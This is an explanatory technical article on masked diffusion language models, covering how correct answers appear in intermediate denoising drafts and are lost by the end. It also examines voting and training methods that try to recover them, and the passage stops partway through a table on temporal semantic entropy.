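# Correct answers that appear midway through denoising in diffusion language models and are then lost

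## How a masked diffusion language model fills in an answer

A language model produces text in tokens, which are roughly words or parts of words. Most language models write from left to right. They compute a probability for every possible next token given the text so far, add one token, and run again. A diffusion language model instead starts with a row of placeholders as long as the whole response and turns them into text over many passes, often several positions at a time and not necessarily in reading order. The name comes from image generators, which turn noise into a picture in the same gradual way.

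In a masked diffusion language model, the placeholder is a special mask token, and at every pass the model predicts a token for each position that is still masked. A complete draft of the response, including the answer, therefore exists from the first pass. In August 2025, three research groups reported that the correct answer often appears in these early drafts, and two of them stressed that it is sometimes lost by the end. Interpreting those reports requires distinguishing the tokens the model has already written into the response at a given pass from those it has only predicted.

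### Training

A masked diffusion language model is trained to fill in blanks. In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe how they trained LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model that many later experiments use. For each training text, they draw a random number t between 0 and 1, replace each token with a mask with probability t, and have the model predict the original tokens. Because t varies, the model trains on texts that range from nearly complete to almost entirely masked. Older masked language models such as BERT were trained at one fixed masking ratio, so they weren't trained to start from a fully masked text.

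The quantity that training minimizes is

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left( \frac{1}{t} \sum_{i\ \text{masked}} \log p_\theta(x_0^i \mid x_t) \right)$$

where x₀ is the original text, x_t the masked copy, and p_θ the probability that the model gives to the right token at position i. Only masked positions count. The factor 1/t evens things out: at t = 0.25 an eight-token text has two gaps on average and each counts four times, while at t = 1 all eight count once. This loss is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the text, which makes LLaDA a generative model in the full sense and more than a gap-filler.

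The network is a Transformer, as in left-to-right models, but without the causal mask, which stops each position from using anything to its right. Nie and colleagues trained it from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens and then on 4.5 million prompt-response pairs, in which they masked only the responses. They padded short responses with end-of-sequence tokens and trained the model to predict those too, so LLaDA learned to finish a short response inside a long canvas (the fixed row of output positions). The padding also has a side effect in decoding.

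In *Dream 7B*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) started from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary left-to-right model, and continued with masked training on 580 billion tokens, about a quarter of LLaDA's data. They also replaced the uniform 1/t weight with a separate weight for each gap, based on how much unmasked text is nearby.

### Decoding

Generation reverses the masking. The user sets the length of the canvas and the number of denoising steps in advance, and every position starts out masked. *MDPO* (He, Renz and colleagues, 2025) divides each step into two parts. First, the model predicts a token for every masked position, which produces a text with no gaps. Then the decoder masks some of those predictions again. The remaining predictions are committed, meaning they stay in the text for good, so the next step begins with a little more context.

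The schedule determines how many predictions the decoder remasks. Time runs from t = 1 down to 0, and in a step from t to a lower noise level s, the decoder remasks a fraction s/t of the positions it has just predicted. With eight positions and four equal steps, it remasks six of eight predictions, then four of six, then two of four, and finally none, so two tokens become permanent at each step.

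The remasking rule determines which predictions are kept at each step. Random remasking chooses them at random, the same way masks are placed in training. Low-confidence remasking keeps the predictions to which the model gives the highest probability. Newer decoders often don't keep a fixed number per step. *Fast at the Frontier, Wrong at the Fallback* (Makarov, Xu and Kang, 2026) describes the usual policy in open models, which is to commit every position whose confidence reaches a threshold (0.9 in the paper's tests), or the single most confident position if none does.

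The decoder can also work block by block, which papers call semi-autoregressive decoding. It divides the canvas into blocks and completes them from left to right, filling positions in any order within each block. LLaDA still predicts the tokens in later blocks at every step, but the decoder keeps none of those predictions until it reaches those blocks.

The choice of rule can matter a great deal. Nie and colleagues compared three settings on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, using a canvas of 512 positions and 256 steps. Training the "Base" model on prompts and responses produces the "Instruct" model.

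| Remasking rule | LLaDA 8B Base, % correct | LLaDA 8B Instruct, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.3 | 72.0 |
| Low-confidence, whole canvas | 64.7 | 12.9 |
| Low-confidence, blocks of 32 | 64.4 | 73.8 |

The collapse to 12.9% is a side effect of the padding. The Instruct model was trained on so many end-of-sequence tokens that it predicts them with high confidence, and a rule that keeps the most confident predictions fills the canvas with them. Makarov and colleagues tested this explanation. In their runs, LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 77.7% with 32-token blocks to 13.2% with a single block of 256. When they allowed the end token only at the leftmost masked position, accuracy recovered to 64.5%, so early endings account for most of the loss but not all of it. He and colleagues write that low-confidence remasking significantly outperforms random remasking. This is clearly true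 for the Base model, but for the Instruct model the advantage appears only with blocks and is less than two points.

Canvas length matters less, at least above a certain size. LLaDA Instruct solved 75.3%, 73.8% and 75.3% of GSM8K on canvases of 256, 512 and 1,024 positions. But *Time Is a Feature* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports 68.5% at 128 positions and 76.3% at 256, presumably because some worked solutions don't fit in 128. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle with short solutions, the longest canvas in that paper gave the worst result.

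The number of steps determines how many tokens the decoder commits at once. Both groups often used half as many steps as positions, so the decoder committed two tokens per step. Nie and colleagues found that the Base model's accuracy rose as the step count approached the canvas length. The model predicts each position separately within a step, so two tokens can each be plausible but not fit together. A confidence threshold seems to prevent most of this loss of accuracy on easy problems, since Makarov and colleagues saw GSM8K accuracy change by at most two points when they committed several tokens per step instead of one.

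### A small example

The invented run below follows the rules of low-confidence remasking, with four steps and a canvas of eight positions. The question is "Ann has 3 red pens and twice as many blue pens. How many pens does she have?", and the correct answer is 9. Bold marks committed tokens, and parentheses mark provisional predictions, which are the model's current best tokens for positions that are still masked.

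| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **3** | (+) | (3) | (×) | (2) | **=** | (9) | (end) |
| 2 | **3** | **+** | **3** | (×) | (2) | **=** | (9) | (end) |
| 3 | **3** | **+** | **3** | **+** | **2** | **=** | (9) | (end) |
| 4 | **3** | **+** | **3** | **+** | **2** | **=** | **8** | **end** |

Each row shows the canvas at the end of a step. At step 3 the model's best token for position 4 switches from a multiplication sign to a plus sign, and the decoder commits it. The row then reads 3 + 3 + 2 = 9, a false equation that ends in the right answer. This can happen because the model predicted the 9 and the plus sign in the same pass, while position 4 was still masked. At step 4 the plus sign is part of the input, so the model's best prediction for the answer becomes 8, and the decoder commits that.

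### Committed tokens and provisional predictions

The model's best guess for position 7 was 9 for three steps. The guess changed at the fourth step, and the model never committed a 9 to the canvas.

The same is true of lost answers under standard decoding generally. In the equations that Nie and colleagues give for the reverse process, a token that is no longer masked carries over to the next step with probability 1. Wang and colleagues write that later steps "overwrite" correct answers, and the word suggests that the model erases something it had written. Under LLaDA's standard rules it cannot do so. The overwritten answer is a provisional prediction that changed before the decoder committed it. (Some decoders can put a committed token back under the mask, but they are modifications of the standard procedure.)

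An answer can therefore be lost only while at least one of its tokens is still masked, because later steps cannot change committed tokens. Mistakes committed elsewhere in the text are also permanent and, as with the plus sign, can turn a correct provisional answer into a wrong one. Block-by-block decoding keeps answers at the end of a response provisional for longer. On a canvas of 128 positions with blocks of 32 and 64 steps, the decoder reaches the last block only at step 49, so an answer there stays provisional at least until then.

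To read off an intermediate answer, one keeps the committed tokens, fills each masked position with the model's top prediction, and runs the same extraction program used to grade the final output. This needs no extra passes through the model because the decoder already computes those predictions. The resulting drafts can be rough, and when Wang and colleagues measured how stable the answers were, they discarded those their program could not parse. An answer of several tokens can also be partly committed and partly provisional. A change in the surrounding text may lead the program to pick out a different number, so the extracted answer can change even when the mathematical result has not.

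### The benchmarks

Work of this kind needs questions with short answers that a program can check at every step. Six sets recur:

- GSM8K has about 8,500 grade-school word problems, roughly 1,000 of them for testing, which take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic.
- MATH-500 consists of 500 high-school competition problems from the larger MATH collection.
- SVAMP contains short, elementary word problems about a single situation.
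- Countdown asks for a way to reach a target number from a given set of numbers, three in Wang and colleagues' version, by basic arithmetic.
- Sudoku requires filling a grid so that no digit repeats in a row, column or box.
- MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects.

The benchmarks differ widely in difficulty for these models. On the 128-position canvas, Wang and colleagues measured LLaDA Instruct's final pass rates (the share of questions with a correct final answer) at 84.0% on SVAMP, 68.5% on GSM8K, 27.4% on MATH-500 and 20.3% on Countdown. A further fine-tuned version scored 12.2% on Sudoku. Ye and colleagues treat Countdown and Sudoku as tests of planning, where prediction from both sides should help, and Dream beat Qwen2.5 on Sudoku by 81.0% to 21.0%. Ye and colleagues used a different test set-up, so their figures are not directly comparable with Wang and colleagues'.

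For MMLU, Nie and colleagues gave LLaDA Instruct only three positions to fill, one for the letter of the answer and two for end tokens. This leaves no room for written reasoning, so an early answer on MMLU means something different from an early answer on GSM8K, where the model would normally work through the problem first.

### Models in use in late 2026

LLaDA-8B remains a standard research model. Wang and colleagues also used LLaDA-1.5, a version with further post-training. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) introduces a successor, iLLaDA, which keeps the same masked training objective. Makarov and colleagues (November 2026) studied LLaDA, Fast-dLLM v2, which adapts Qwen2.5 to diffusion within blocks, and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion at 3 and 8 billion parameters. In their experiments, all of these models decode by the commit-once rule.

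Google's open-weight DiffusionGemma can overwrite a visible answer within a block, because tokens become permanent only when the whole block is done. *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026) announced the model on June 10, 2026. It has 25.2 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active at a time, and *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) reports that it produces around 20 tokens per pass on average. In the Google benchmarks reproduced in The Decoder's *Google's new open model DiffusionGemma generates text from noise*, it runs about three and a half times as fast as the Gemma 4 model of the same size but scores lower on every quality test. According to Google's *DiffusionGemma* guide for developers, the model begins with a canvas of 256 random tokens instead of masks, and the sampler can replace a token with a random one if confidence in it drops. Results about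 committed tokens in LLaDA therefore need to be tested again before they are applied to DiffusionGemma.

The main commercial diffusion language models are Inception's Mercury series. *Diffusion at Scale* introduced Mercury 3 on October 19, 2026. It generates 1,068 tokens per second, has a context of one million tokens, and has more than 40 times the parameters of the first Mercury. Customers can use it through Inception's own interface or through resellers such as OpenRouter. A month earlier, *Introducing Mercury 2.5* reported that Mercury 2's users included thousands of developers and dozens of enterprises. The Mercury 3 announcement gives speeds and benchmark scores but no decoding rule, so readers can't tell from it whether an answer that changes during generation was ever committed.

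## Temporal oscillation: correct answers that appear and then disappear

A masked diffusion language model produces a complete draft response at every denoising step, so researchers can grade every draft instead of only the last one. Wang and colleagues did this in August 2025 with two models and four sets of math problems. Depending on the setting, between 2% and 15% of questions had a correct answer at some step but a wrong one at the end. They called this temporal oscillation and later presented the work at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference.

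### Two scores for the same run

Let $e_{i,k}$ be 1 if the draft at step k gives the right answer to question i, and 0 if it doesn't. For N questions and T steps, the two scores are

$$\text{final pass rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_{i,T} \qquad\qquad \text{ever-pass rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{1\le k\le T} e_{i,k}$$

The final pass rate is ordinary accuracy, measured on the last draft. The ever-pass rate is the share of questions for which at least one draft, including the last, had the right answer. The gap between the two is therefore the share of questions that the model had right at some step but wrong at the end.

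A question counts if even one of its 64 drafts is correct. It counts the same whether its answer changes once or goes back and forth ten times, so the gap measures how many answers the model lost, not how much they oscillated.

Wang and colleagues tested LLaDA-8B-Instruct and LLaDA-1.5 on GSM8K, MATH-500, SVAMP and Countdown, with canvases of 128, 256 and 512 positions. They used half as many steps as positions and decoded block by block with low-confidence remasking. The canvas lengths follow *d1* (2025), an earlier paper on reinforcement learning for LLaDA.

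### How large the gap is

Each cell gives the final pass rate, the ever-pass rate and, in parentheses, the gap in percentage points. The rates come from Wang and colleagues.

| Model | Benchmark | 128 positions | 256 positions | 512 positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 68.5 / 80.5 (12.0) | 76.3 / 85.2 (8.9) | 78.2 / 80.3 (2.1) |
| | MATH-500 | 27.4 / 40.2 (12.8) | 33.4 / 45.6 (12.2) | 35.8 / 47.2 (11.4) |
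| | SVAMP | 84.0 / 91.3 (7.3) | 83.3 / 89.3 (6.0) | 84.7 / 86.7 (2.0) |
| | Countdown | 20.3 / 28.1 (7.8) | 21.5 / 27.7 (6.2) | 16.4 / 21.1 (4.7) |
| LLaDA-1.5 | GSM8K | 69.8 / 81.5 (11.7) | 79.4 / 88.9 (9.5) | 81.1 / 83.6 (2.5) |
| | MATH-500 | 29.0 / 39.8 (10.8) | 32.4 / 47.4 (15.0) | 35.4 / 49.2 (13.8) |
| | SVAMP | 85.3 / 90.7 (5.4) | 86.3 / 90.3 (4.0) | 83.3 / 86.0 (2.7) |
| | Countdown | 21.5 / 30.5 (9.0) | 21.1 / 27.0 (5.9) | 20.7 / 25.4 (4.7) |

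Wang and colleagues highlight the 12.0-point gap on GSM8K, which comes from the shortest canvas. With 512 positions, the gap is only 2.1 points. Almost all of that narrowing comes from better final answers, since the ever-pass rate is about the same at 512 positions as on the shortest canvas. One likely reason is that the shortest canvas leaves too little space, so the model may draft the right answer early and then lose it when the reasoning is cut short. *d1* reports a similar pattern in accuracy, which rises by about 7 points from 128 to 256 positions but only about 2.5 from 256 to 512.

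However, space can't be the whole explanation. On SVAMP, the gap for LLaDA-8B shrinks from 7.3 to 2.0 points while the final pass rate barely changes, because the model produced fewer correct intermediate answers on the longer canvas.

The gap hardly changes on MATH-500. The decline from 12.8 to 11.4 points amounts to seven questions out of 500, and LLaDA-1.5 has a larger gap at 512 positions than at 128. Competition problems need longer solutions, so 512 positions may still be too few for many of them, but Wang and colleagues didn't test more than that.

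The table can also be read in terms of the share of failed questions that had a correct answer at some step. For LLaDA-8B on GSM8K, this share is 38% at 128 positions and 10% at 512. On MATH-500, it is about 18% at every length. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) summarizes the finding as correct answers "often" appearing and then being overwritten, which is fair for some of these settings but overstated for others.

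Decoding also turns many wrong answers into right ones. On the 128-position canvas, about 4% of MATH-500 answers were correct at the first step and 27.4% at the last. At least 23% of questions therefore went from wrong to right, while 12.8% were right at some step but wrong at the end. On SVAMP, at least 45% were gained and 7.3% lost, though accuracy fell between steps 3 and 20 before recovering. Wang and colleagues found that the last step is typically the most accurate overall, so a decoder that stopped at a fixed earlier step would usually do worse.

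### Were the lost answers confident ones?

If the model had really worked out an answer before losing it, one might expect it to have been fairly sure of that answer at the time. Wang and colleagues looked at this using token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\log p(v)$$

Here p(v) is the probability of token v. Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one token, and it grows as more tokens become plausible. Wang and colleagues averaged it over the tokens of the predicted answer at each of 64 steps and compared three groups of questions:

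- *Finally-correct* questions have a correct final answer, whatever happened earlier.
- *Intermediate-correct* questions have a correct answer at some step and a wrong one at the end.
- *Always-incorrect* questions never have a correct answer.

Entropy was lowest for questions the model answered correctly at the end. On GSM8K, intermediate-correct questions, which the model answered correctly midway but wrongly at the end, started with lower entropy than questions it never answered correctly, so the model was somewhat more confident on them early on. By the end, the two groups had similar entropy. On SVAMP, intermediate-correct questions still had relatively high entropy at the last step, so the model often gave a wrong final answer with low confidence.

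The evidence for Countdown is weaker. The paper's main text describes the trend there as less stable, but the appendix reports the early difference on all four benchmarks. Some early points are also missing because the grading program could not find an answer in the drafts.

*Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that, in three runs with LLaDA, the model's uncertainty was informative about whether the final answer would be correct, even late in decoding. This is consistent with temporal oscillation.

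These comparisons don't show that the model had solved the intermediate-correct questions. Easier questions probably have both lower entropy and more correct drafts. A question with only a few plausible answers would also have low entropy, and a guess would be more likely to be correct. The early difference on GSM8K is consistent with the model having partly solved these problems, but lucky guesses could produce it too.

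### The lemonade stand

An example from Wang and colleagues shows how an answer can get lost. Millie spends $18 on supplies for three pitchers of lemonade, each holding 12 cups. She sells four cups per hour at $1 each. How much profit does she make per hour if she sells everything?

She has 36 cups, so selling them takes nine hours. The supplies cost $18 / 9 = $2 per hour and she takes in $4 per hour, which leaves a profit of $2. LLaDA-8B-Instruct drafted the following:

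| Step | Calculation in the draft | Answer in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| 54 | $4 − $2 = $2 | 2 |
| 61 | $4 − $3 = $2 | 2 |
| 62 | the hourly cost is still wrong | 1 |

At step 54, both the calculation and the answer are correct. By step 61, the hourly cost has changed to $3, which makes the equation false, but the answer is still 2. One step later, the model has changed the answer to 1, the result of $4 − $3.

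The drafts don't show which tokens the decoder had already committed, but its rules allow a reasonable guess. The step numbers fit a run of 64 steps on 128 positions, in which at most eight positions are still masked when step 61 begins. The answer must still have been provisional then, because it changed afterward. As in the invented example about pens, the decoder probably committed the wrong cost while the answer was still masked, and the model then changed the answer to match on the next pass.

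The written reasoning also skips from revenue of $4 per hour to the subtraction, without working out the nine hours or dividing $18 by nine. Nothing on the canvas supported a cost of $2 over a cost of $3. A longer canvas might have left room for the missing division, which would be consistent with the smaller gap on GSM8K at 512 positions.

This suggests that some answers are lost because the decoder commits to a mistake in the reasoning before it commits to an answer. Wang and colleagues also attribute many of the losses to flawed reasoning paths, but they don't count them. In all the examples they print, their voting method, which picks the most consistent answer across steps, recovered the right answer. The examples are therefore unlikely to include questions where a single draft was correct by luck.

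The order in which LLaDA fills positions makes this kind of loss plausible. *Lost in Diffusion* (2026) found that LLaDA works mostly from left to right in practice, with reversals of one or two tokens, so reasoning placed before the answer tends to become permanent first. Dream fills positions in a more flexible order, so it may lose answers in other ways.

Some evidence also suggests that a model's ability to use new information depends on how many of its decisions are still open. *The Answer Is Not the State* (2026) supplied correct evidence at different points during decoding. For Dream, the benefit shrank as the share of open decisions fell from 78% at step 2 to 16% at step 20. LLaDA had only 22% open at step 2 and showed no comparable benefit. Correct information can thus improve an answer that is still open, just as a wrong number made Millie's worse. But because the two models differed,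 one mechanism may not explain every lost answer.

Some losses may not involve reasoning. In another example from Wang and colleagues, the model has the correct answer, 25, at step 55, but by step 64 the answer is 2. Since 2 is the first digit of 25, the model may have just dropped the second digit.

### How much of the gap is luck?

The ever-pass rate is biased upward because it counts a question as solved if any draft is correct, and identifying the correct draft requires already knowing the answer. The rate can't be lower than the final pass rate, and grading more drafts of the same run can raise it but never lower it. Wang and colleagues therefore present it as an upper bound on what a decoder could achieve by choosing among the drafts.

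A simple calculation shows how strong the bias could be. Suppose a model can't solve a problem and guesses a new answer at each of 64 steps, with a 1% chance of being right each time. If the guesses are independent, the chance that at least one is right is

$$1 - 0.99^{64} \approx 0.47$$

Over many such problems, the model would have a final pass rate of 1% and an ever-pass rate of 47%, a gap of 46 points, even though all its correct answers would arise by chance.

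The same issue arises with pass@k, a common measure of the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows that as k grows very large, pass@k approaches the share of tasks that the model has any chance of solving. A different paper with the same main title, *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), points out that the standard formula assumes independent attempts.

Drafts from a single run are far from independent. In Wang and colleagues' setup, the decoder adds only two tokens per step, so the model makes each prediction from almost the same text as the last and will often repeat its answer. Once the decoder has committed the whole answer, later drafts normally have to repeat it. If the answer changes only four times during a run, the model has made about five guesses, and the chance that at least one is correct in the example above drops from 47% to about 5%.

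The published rates also give a rough check on whether luck could explain the whole gap. On GSM8K with 128 positions, 38% of the questions LLaDA-8B finally failed had a correct answer among the 63 earlier drafts. Independent guesses would need a success rate of about 0.8% per draft to produce that. With 512 positions there are 255 earlier drafts, but only 10% of the failed questions had a correct one, or about 0.04% per draft. If luck were the main cause, four times as many drafts should have raised the share of failed questions with a correct draft. The comparison is imperfect because the longer canvas also changes the responses, and many of its extra steps may only fill in end tokens after the answer. Still, random guessing at a steady rate doesn't fit these numbers.

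The chance of a lucky guess also depends on the type of question. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, and three independent guesses have a 58% chance of including the correct answer. A numerical answer could be almost anything, so blind guesses rarely succeed. None of the four benchmarks is multiple-choice, so guessing explains less of their gaps than it would for gaps of the same size on MMLU, which is multiple-choice.

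Guesses at numerical answers aren't completely random, though. An SVAMP problem is short and contains few numbers, so adding or subtracting two of them will sometimes give the right result. This may be part of why 39% of SVAMP answers were correct at the first step, when the model had only the question. The grading program checks only the answer, so a draft with the right number counts as correct even if its reasoning is nonsensical.

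A stricter version of the ever-pass rate could count an answer only if it stays correct for several steps in a row. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) applied a similar filter to language models that write out their reasoning, tracking the predicted answer at successive points in the reasoning. On questions with numerical answers, the prediction changed about eight times on average, or about twice when short-lived changes were excluded. Intermediate answers are therefore unstable in other language models too, and many of the changes are brief. If many changes in LLaDA's drafts are also brief, the stricter count would give a smaller gap. Millie's answer was correct at both step 54 and step 61, so it would probably still count.

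### Repeat measurements and newer models

In *MetaState*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the gap again using LLaDA-8B-Instruct on a subset of GSM8K. With 256 steps, the final pass rate was 63.0% and the ever-pass rate was 79.0%, a gap of 16 points. The largest gap Wang and colleagues found for the same model on GSM8K was 12.0 points.

This result helps answer one possible objection to the original measurement, that using half as many steps as positions lowers the final pass rate. *Beyond Surface Reasoning* (2025) found that when a model wrote 80 tokens on a 128-position canvas, using 64 steps reduced accuracy by more than 10%. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses as many steps as positions on GSM8K and MATH to improve performance, and half as many only on Countdown and Sudoku. Some of the answers in Wang and colleagues' runs may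 therefore have been lost because the decoder committed two tokens at once that didn't fit together. But Xia and colleagues' usual canvas has 256 positions, so their 256 steps would mean one token per step, and the gap remained.

Their figures also show when the gap opens up:

| Part of the run | Average pass rate, % | Average ever-pass rate up to that point, % | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1–85 | 31.6 | 46.0 | 14.4 |
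| Steps 86–170 | 56.3 | 73.9 | 17.6 |
| Steps 171–256 | 60.7 | 77.7 | 17.0 |

The gap was already 14.4 points in the first third of the run and changed little after that, so late losses like the one in the lemonade example probably don't account for most of it. The model may still have recovered some early losses and then lost other answers later. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, saw the gap widen gradually on GSM8K and Countdown. The ever-pass rate in the table rises much more slowly after the middle of the run, which is further evidence that the answers are not independent guesses with the same chance of success at every step.

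Xia and colleagues explain the losses differently. After each step, the decoder passes on only the committed tokens and discards the model's internal calculations, so the model has to work out everything else again and may get a different result. They call this the "Information Island" problem. They added a small memory that carries information between steps, leaving the original model unchanged, and the final pass rate rose from 63.0% to 66.0%, while the ever-pass rate stayed at 79.0%.

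They conclude that the memory helped the model keep correct answers it could already reach. That may be right, but the evidence is weak. The whole-number percentages would fit a subset of 100 questions, in which case the improvement is three questions. In the first third of the run, the memory raised both rates by about nine points and left the gap between them unchanged. The explanation is compatible with the lemonade example, where at step 62 the model had no record that it had earlier put the cost at $2.

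Published ever-pass rates seem to cover only the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA models and their fine-tuned versions. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) introduced masked diffusion models with up to 100 billion parameters, converted from left-to-right models, and it's not clear whether these lose answers at a similar rate. Canvases have also grown, and the iLLaDA evaluations in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* use up to 2,048 positions on GSM8K and 4,096 on MATH. If the trend in Wang and colleagues' results continues, the gap on GSM8K should be small at that length, but their MATH-500 results don't suggest the same for MATH.

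Longer responses also create a new way to lose an answer. On some difficult problems, iLLaDA repeatedly rechecks its work and never gives a final answer. Its developers reduce these loops by gradually raising the probability of the token that ends the reasoning. If a correct answer appeared in an earlier draft of such a response, it would count as lost under the ever-pass rate, even though no wrong answer replaced it.

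## Using the intermediate answers: voting across steps and rewarding stability

Standard decoding returns the last draft and discards the others. Wang and colleagues proposed two ways to use the discarded drafts. Temporal self-consistency voting leaves the model unchanged and returns the answer with the most support across the steps of a run. Temporal consistency reinforcement trains the model further so that its drafts agree more with each other. Voting recovered about a fifth of the gap between LLaDA-8B's final and ever-pass rates. The training more than doubled accuracy on Countdown, even without answer labels, but the gains on other benchmarks were much smaller.

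### Voting across the steps of one run

Let $a_k$ be the answer in the draft at step k, and $w_k$ the weight of that step. For a run of T steps, the method returns

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{k=1}^{T} w_k\,\mathbf{1}[a_k = a]$$

The last factor is 1 if the draft's answer means the same as a, and 0 otherwise. Each candidate answer therefore receives the total weight of the steps that produced it. Wang and colleagues compared three sets of weights, shown here for a run of 64 steps:

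| Weighting | Formula | Step 1 | Step 32 | Step 64 | Final steps needed for a majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33 |
| Linear | (k − 1)/T | 0 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 19 |
| Exponential | exp(5(k − 1)/T) | 1 | 11.3 | 137 | 9 |

The 5 in the exponential formula is a parameter, α, that sets how strongly the vote favors late steps.

Suppose one answer appears at steps 54 to 61 and another replaces it at steps 62 to 64. Under exponential weighting, the first answer gets a total weight of about 671 and the second about 382, so the first wins the vote even though each of the last three steps counts for more. The lemonade problem, where the correct answer disappeared at step 62, could be such a case. A third answer held through all 53 earlier steps would beat both with 761, but early drafts rarely give the same answer that consistently.

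Voting across steps comes from self-consistency, a method for left-to-right models in which the model writes several complete solutions to a question and returns the most common answer. Writing ten solutions takes about ten times as much compute as writing one, while voting across steps needs only one run. However, its votes are less independent than votes from separate solutions, because a wrong number committed early can affect all the later drafts.

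### Which lost answers a vote can recover

Late weighting also limits what the vote can change. Suppose the final answer has been in place for the last fraction x of the run. For a large number of steps, its share of the total weight is approximately

$$\frac{e^{5} - e^{5(1-x)}}{e^{5} - 1} \approx 1 - e^{-5x}$$

This reaches one half when x = ln 2 / 5, about 0.14, so an answer that holds for roughly the last 14% of the steps wins even if every earlier draft agrees on a different one. In a run of 64 steps, the final nine steps carry 50.8% of the weight and the final eight carry 46.8%. Voting can therefore recover a correct answer only if the answer was still changing during the last eight steps.

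Many correct answers are probably lost too early for voting to recover them. In Xia and colleagues' runs, most of the gap opened in the first third of the steps, and exponential weighting gives that third only about 3% of the total vote.

The limit is more restrictive on long canvases. With 512 positions and 256 steps, an answer must hold for the last 36 steps to be safe from being outvoted. If the blocks are 32 positions long, the decoder completes the first 416 positions by step 208. Any answer within them stays in place for at least 49 drafts, so voting cannot replace it. Many grade-school solutions are probably shorter than 416 tokens, which may be one reason voting has little effect at this length.

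### Results against the ceiling

Each cell below gives the accuracy Wang and colleagues report for LLaDA-8B-Instruct before and after exponential voting. The ever-pass rate, in parentheses, is the highest accuracy voting could reach.

| Benchmark | 128 positions | 256 positions | 512 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.5 → 70.1 (80.5) | 76.3 → 78.7 (85.2) | 78.2 → 78.9 (80.3) |
| MATH-500 | 27.4 → 28.4 (40.2) | 33.4 → 35.6 (45.6) | 35.8 → 36.2 (47.2) |
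| SVAMP | 84.0 → 86.0 (91.3) | 83.3 → 84.3 (89.3) | 84.7 → 84.7 (86.7) |
| Countdown | 20.3 → 25.0 (28.1) | 21.5 → 23.4 (27.7) | 16.4 → 16.4 (21.1) |

Voting gained 1.5 points on average, while the average gap was 7.8 points. On GSM8K, it recovered 13% of the gap at 128 positions and 27% at 256. The best result was on Countdown at 128 positions, where it recovered 60%. LLaDA-1.5 gained 1.2 points on average.

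Weighting every step equally lowered accuracy in 16 of the 24 combinations of model, benchmark and length. On Countdown at 512 positions, LLaDA-8B's accuracy fell from 16.4% to 11.3%. Early answers are mostly wrong on the harder benchmarks, and with equal weights they can outvote a correct late answer.

Wang and colleagues tried values of α from 1 to 11. Every value raised average accuracy, and 5 raised it the most, by the 1.5 points they report as their main result. They seem to have chosen α using the evaluation questions, so the reported gain may be slightly too high. But the other values also helped, so this choice can't explain the whole gain.

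### A second group's test of voting

In August 2026, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix-Denoising Consistency*, tested the voting method again on LLaDA-8B, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream-7B. They used as many steps as positions, so the decoder usually committed one token per step instead of two. With blocks of 32, the setting closest to the original, exponential voting changed LLaDA-8B's accuracy by the following number of points:

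| Test | GSM8K, 128 / 256 / 512 positions | MATH-500, 128 / 256 / 512 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | +1.6 / +2.4 / +0.7 | +1.0 / +2.2 / +0.4 |
| Ichihara and colleagues | +1.4 / +1.4 / +0.2 | −0.4 / 0.0 / −0.6 |

The GSM8K gain shrank but held up, while the MATH-500 gain did not. However, MATH-500 has only 500 questions, so a 0.4-point loss is two questions, a 1.0-point gain is five, and the original 2.2-point gain is eleven.

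Ichihara and colleagues also decoded the whole canvas at once, without blocks. At the canvas length where each model did best on each benchmark, exponential voting changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +0.3 points. The limit derived above may explain this, because a decoder without blocks can fill in the end of the response earlier, so the final answer may already be in place before the last 14% of the run.

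Their own method generates three new answers by keeping the first 10%, 50% or 90% of a finished response, then masking and regenerating the rest. It then takes a majority vote over the three. Regenerating lets the model abandon a faulty line of reasoning, which voting within one run cannot do, but it takes about two and a half to four times as many denoising steps as a single run.

Whether regeneration is worth the extra computation depends on the decoder. For LLaDA-8B on GSM8K with 256 positions, regeneration raised accuracy from 60.7% to 65.9% in whole-canvas decoding, while voting across steps, which needs almost no extra computation, left it at 60.8%. With blocks of 32, accuracy rose from 74.9% to 76.0% with regeneration and to 76.3% with voting.

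Ordinary voting over complete runs didn't do much better in this test. With 128 positions and no blocks, a majority vote over four runs raised LLaDA-8B's GSM8K accuracy only from 58.3% to 58.9%. Ichihara and colleagues used a low sampling temperature, which keeps the model close to its most probable tokens, so repeated runs often gave the same answer. *dVoting* (2026) makes voting faster for diffusion models, running 1.1 to 4.4 times as fast as ordinary majority voting on LLaDA.

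### Temporal semantic entropy

The training method needs a number for how much the answer varies during a run. Wang and colleagues group the drafts' answers by meaning, so that 0.5 and 1/2 count as the same answer, and compute

$$\text{TSE} = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of drafts whose answer falls in group c. This is temporal semantic entropy. Unlike token entropy, it compares whole answers from different steps.

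For training, Wang and colleagues count only readable answers from the second half of the steps, because earlier ones are less reliable. A run of 64 steps then has at most 32 drafts to compare. Some invented cases, using natural logarithms:

| Answers in the last 32 drafts | TSE |
|---|---|
| The correct answer 32 times | 0 |
| The same wrong answer 32 times | 0 |
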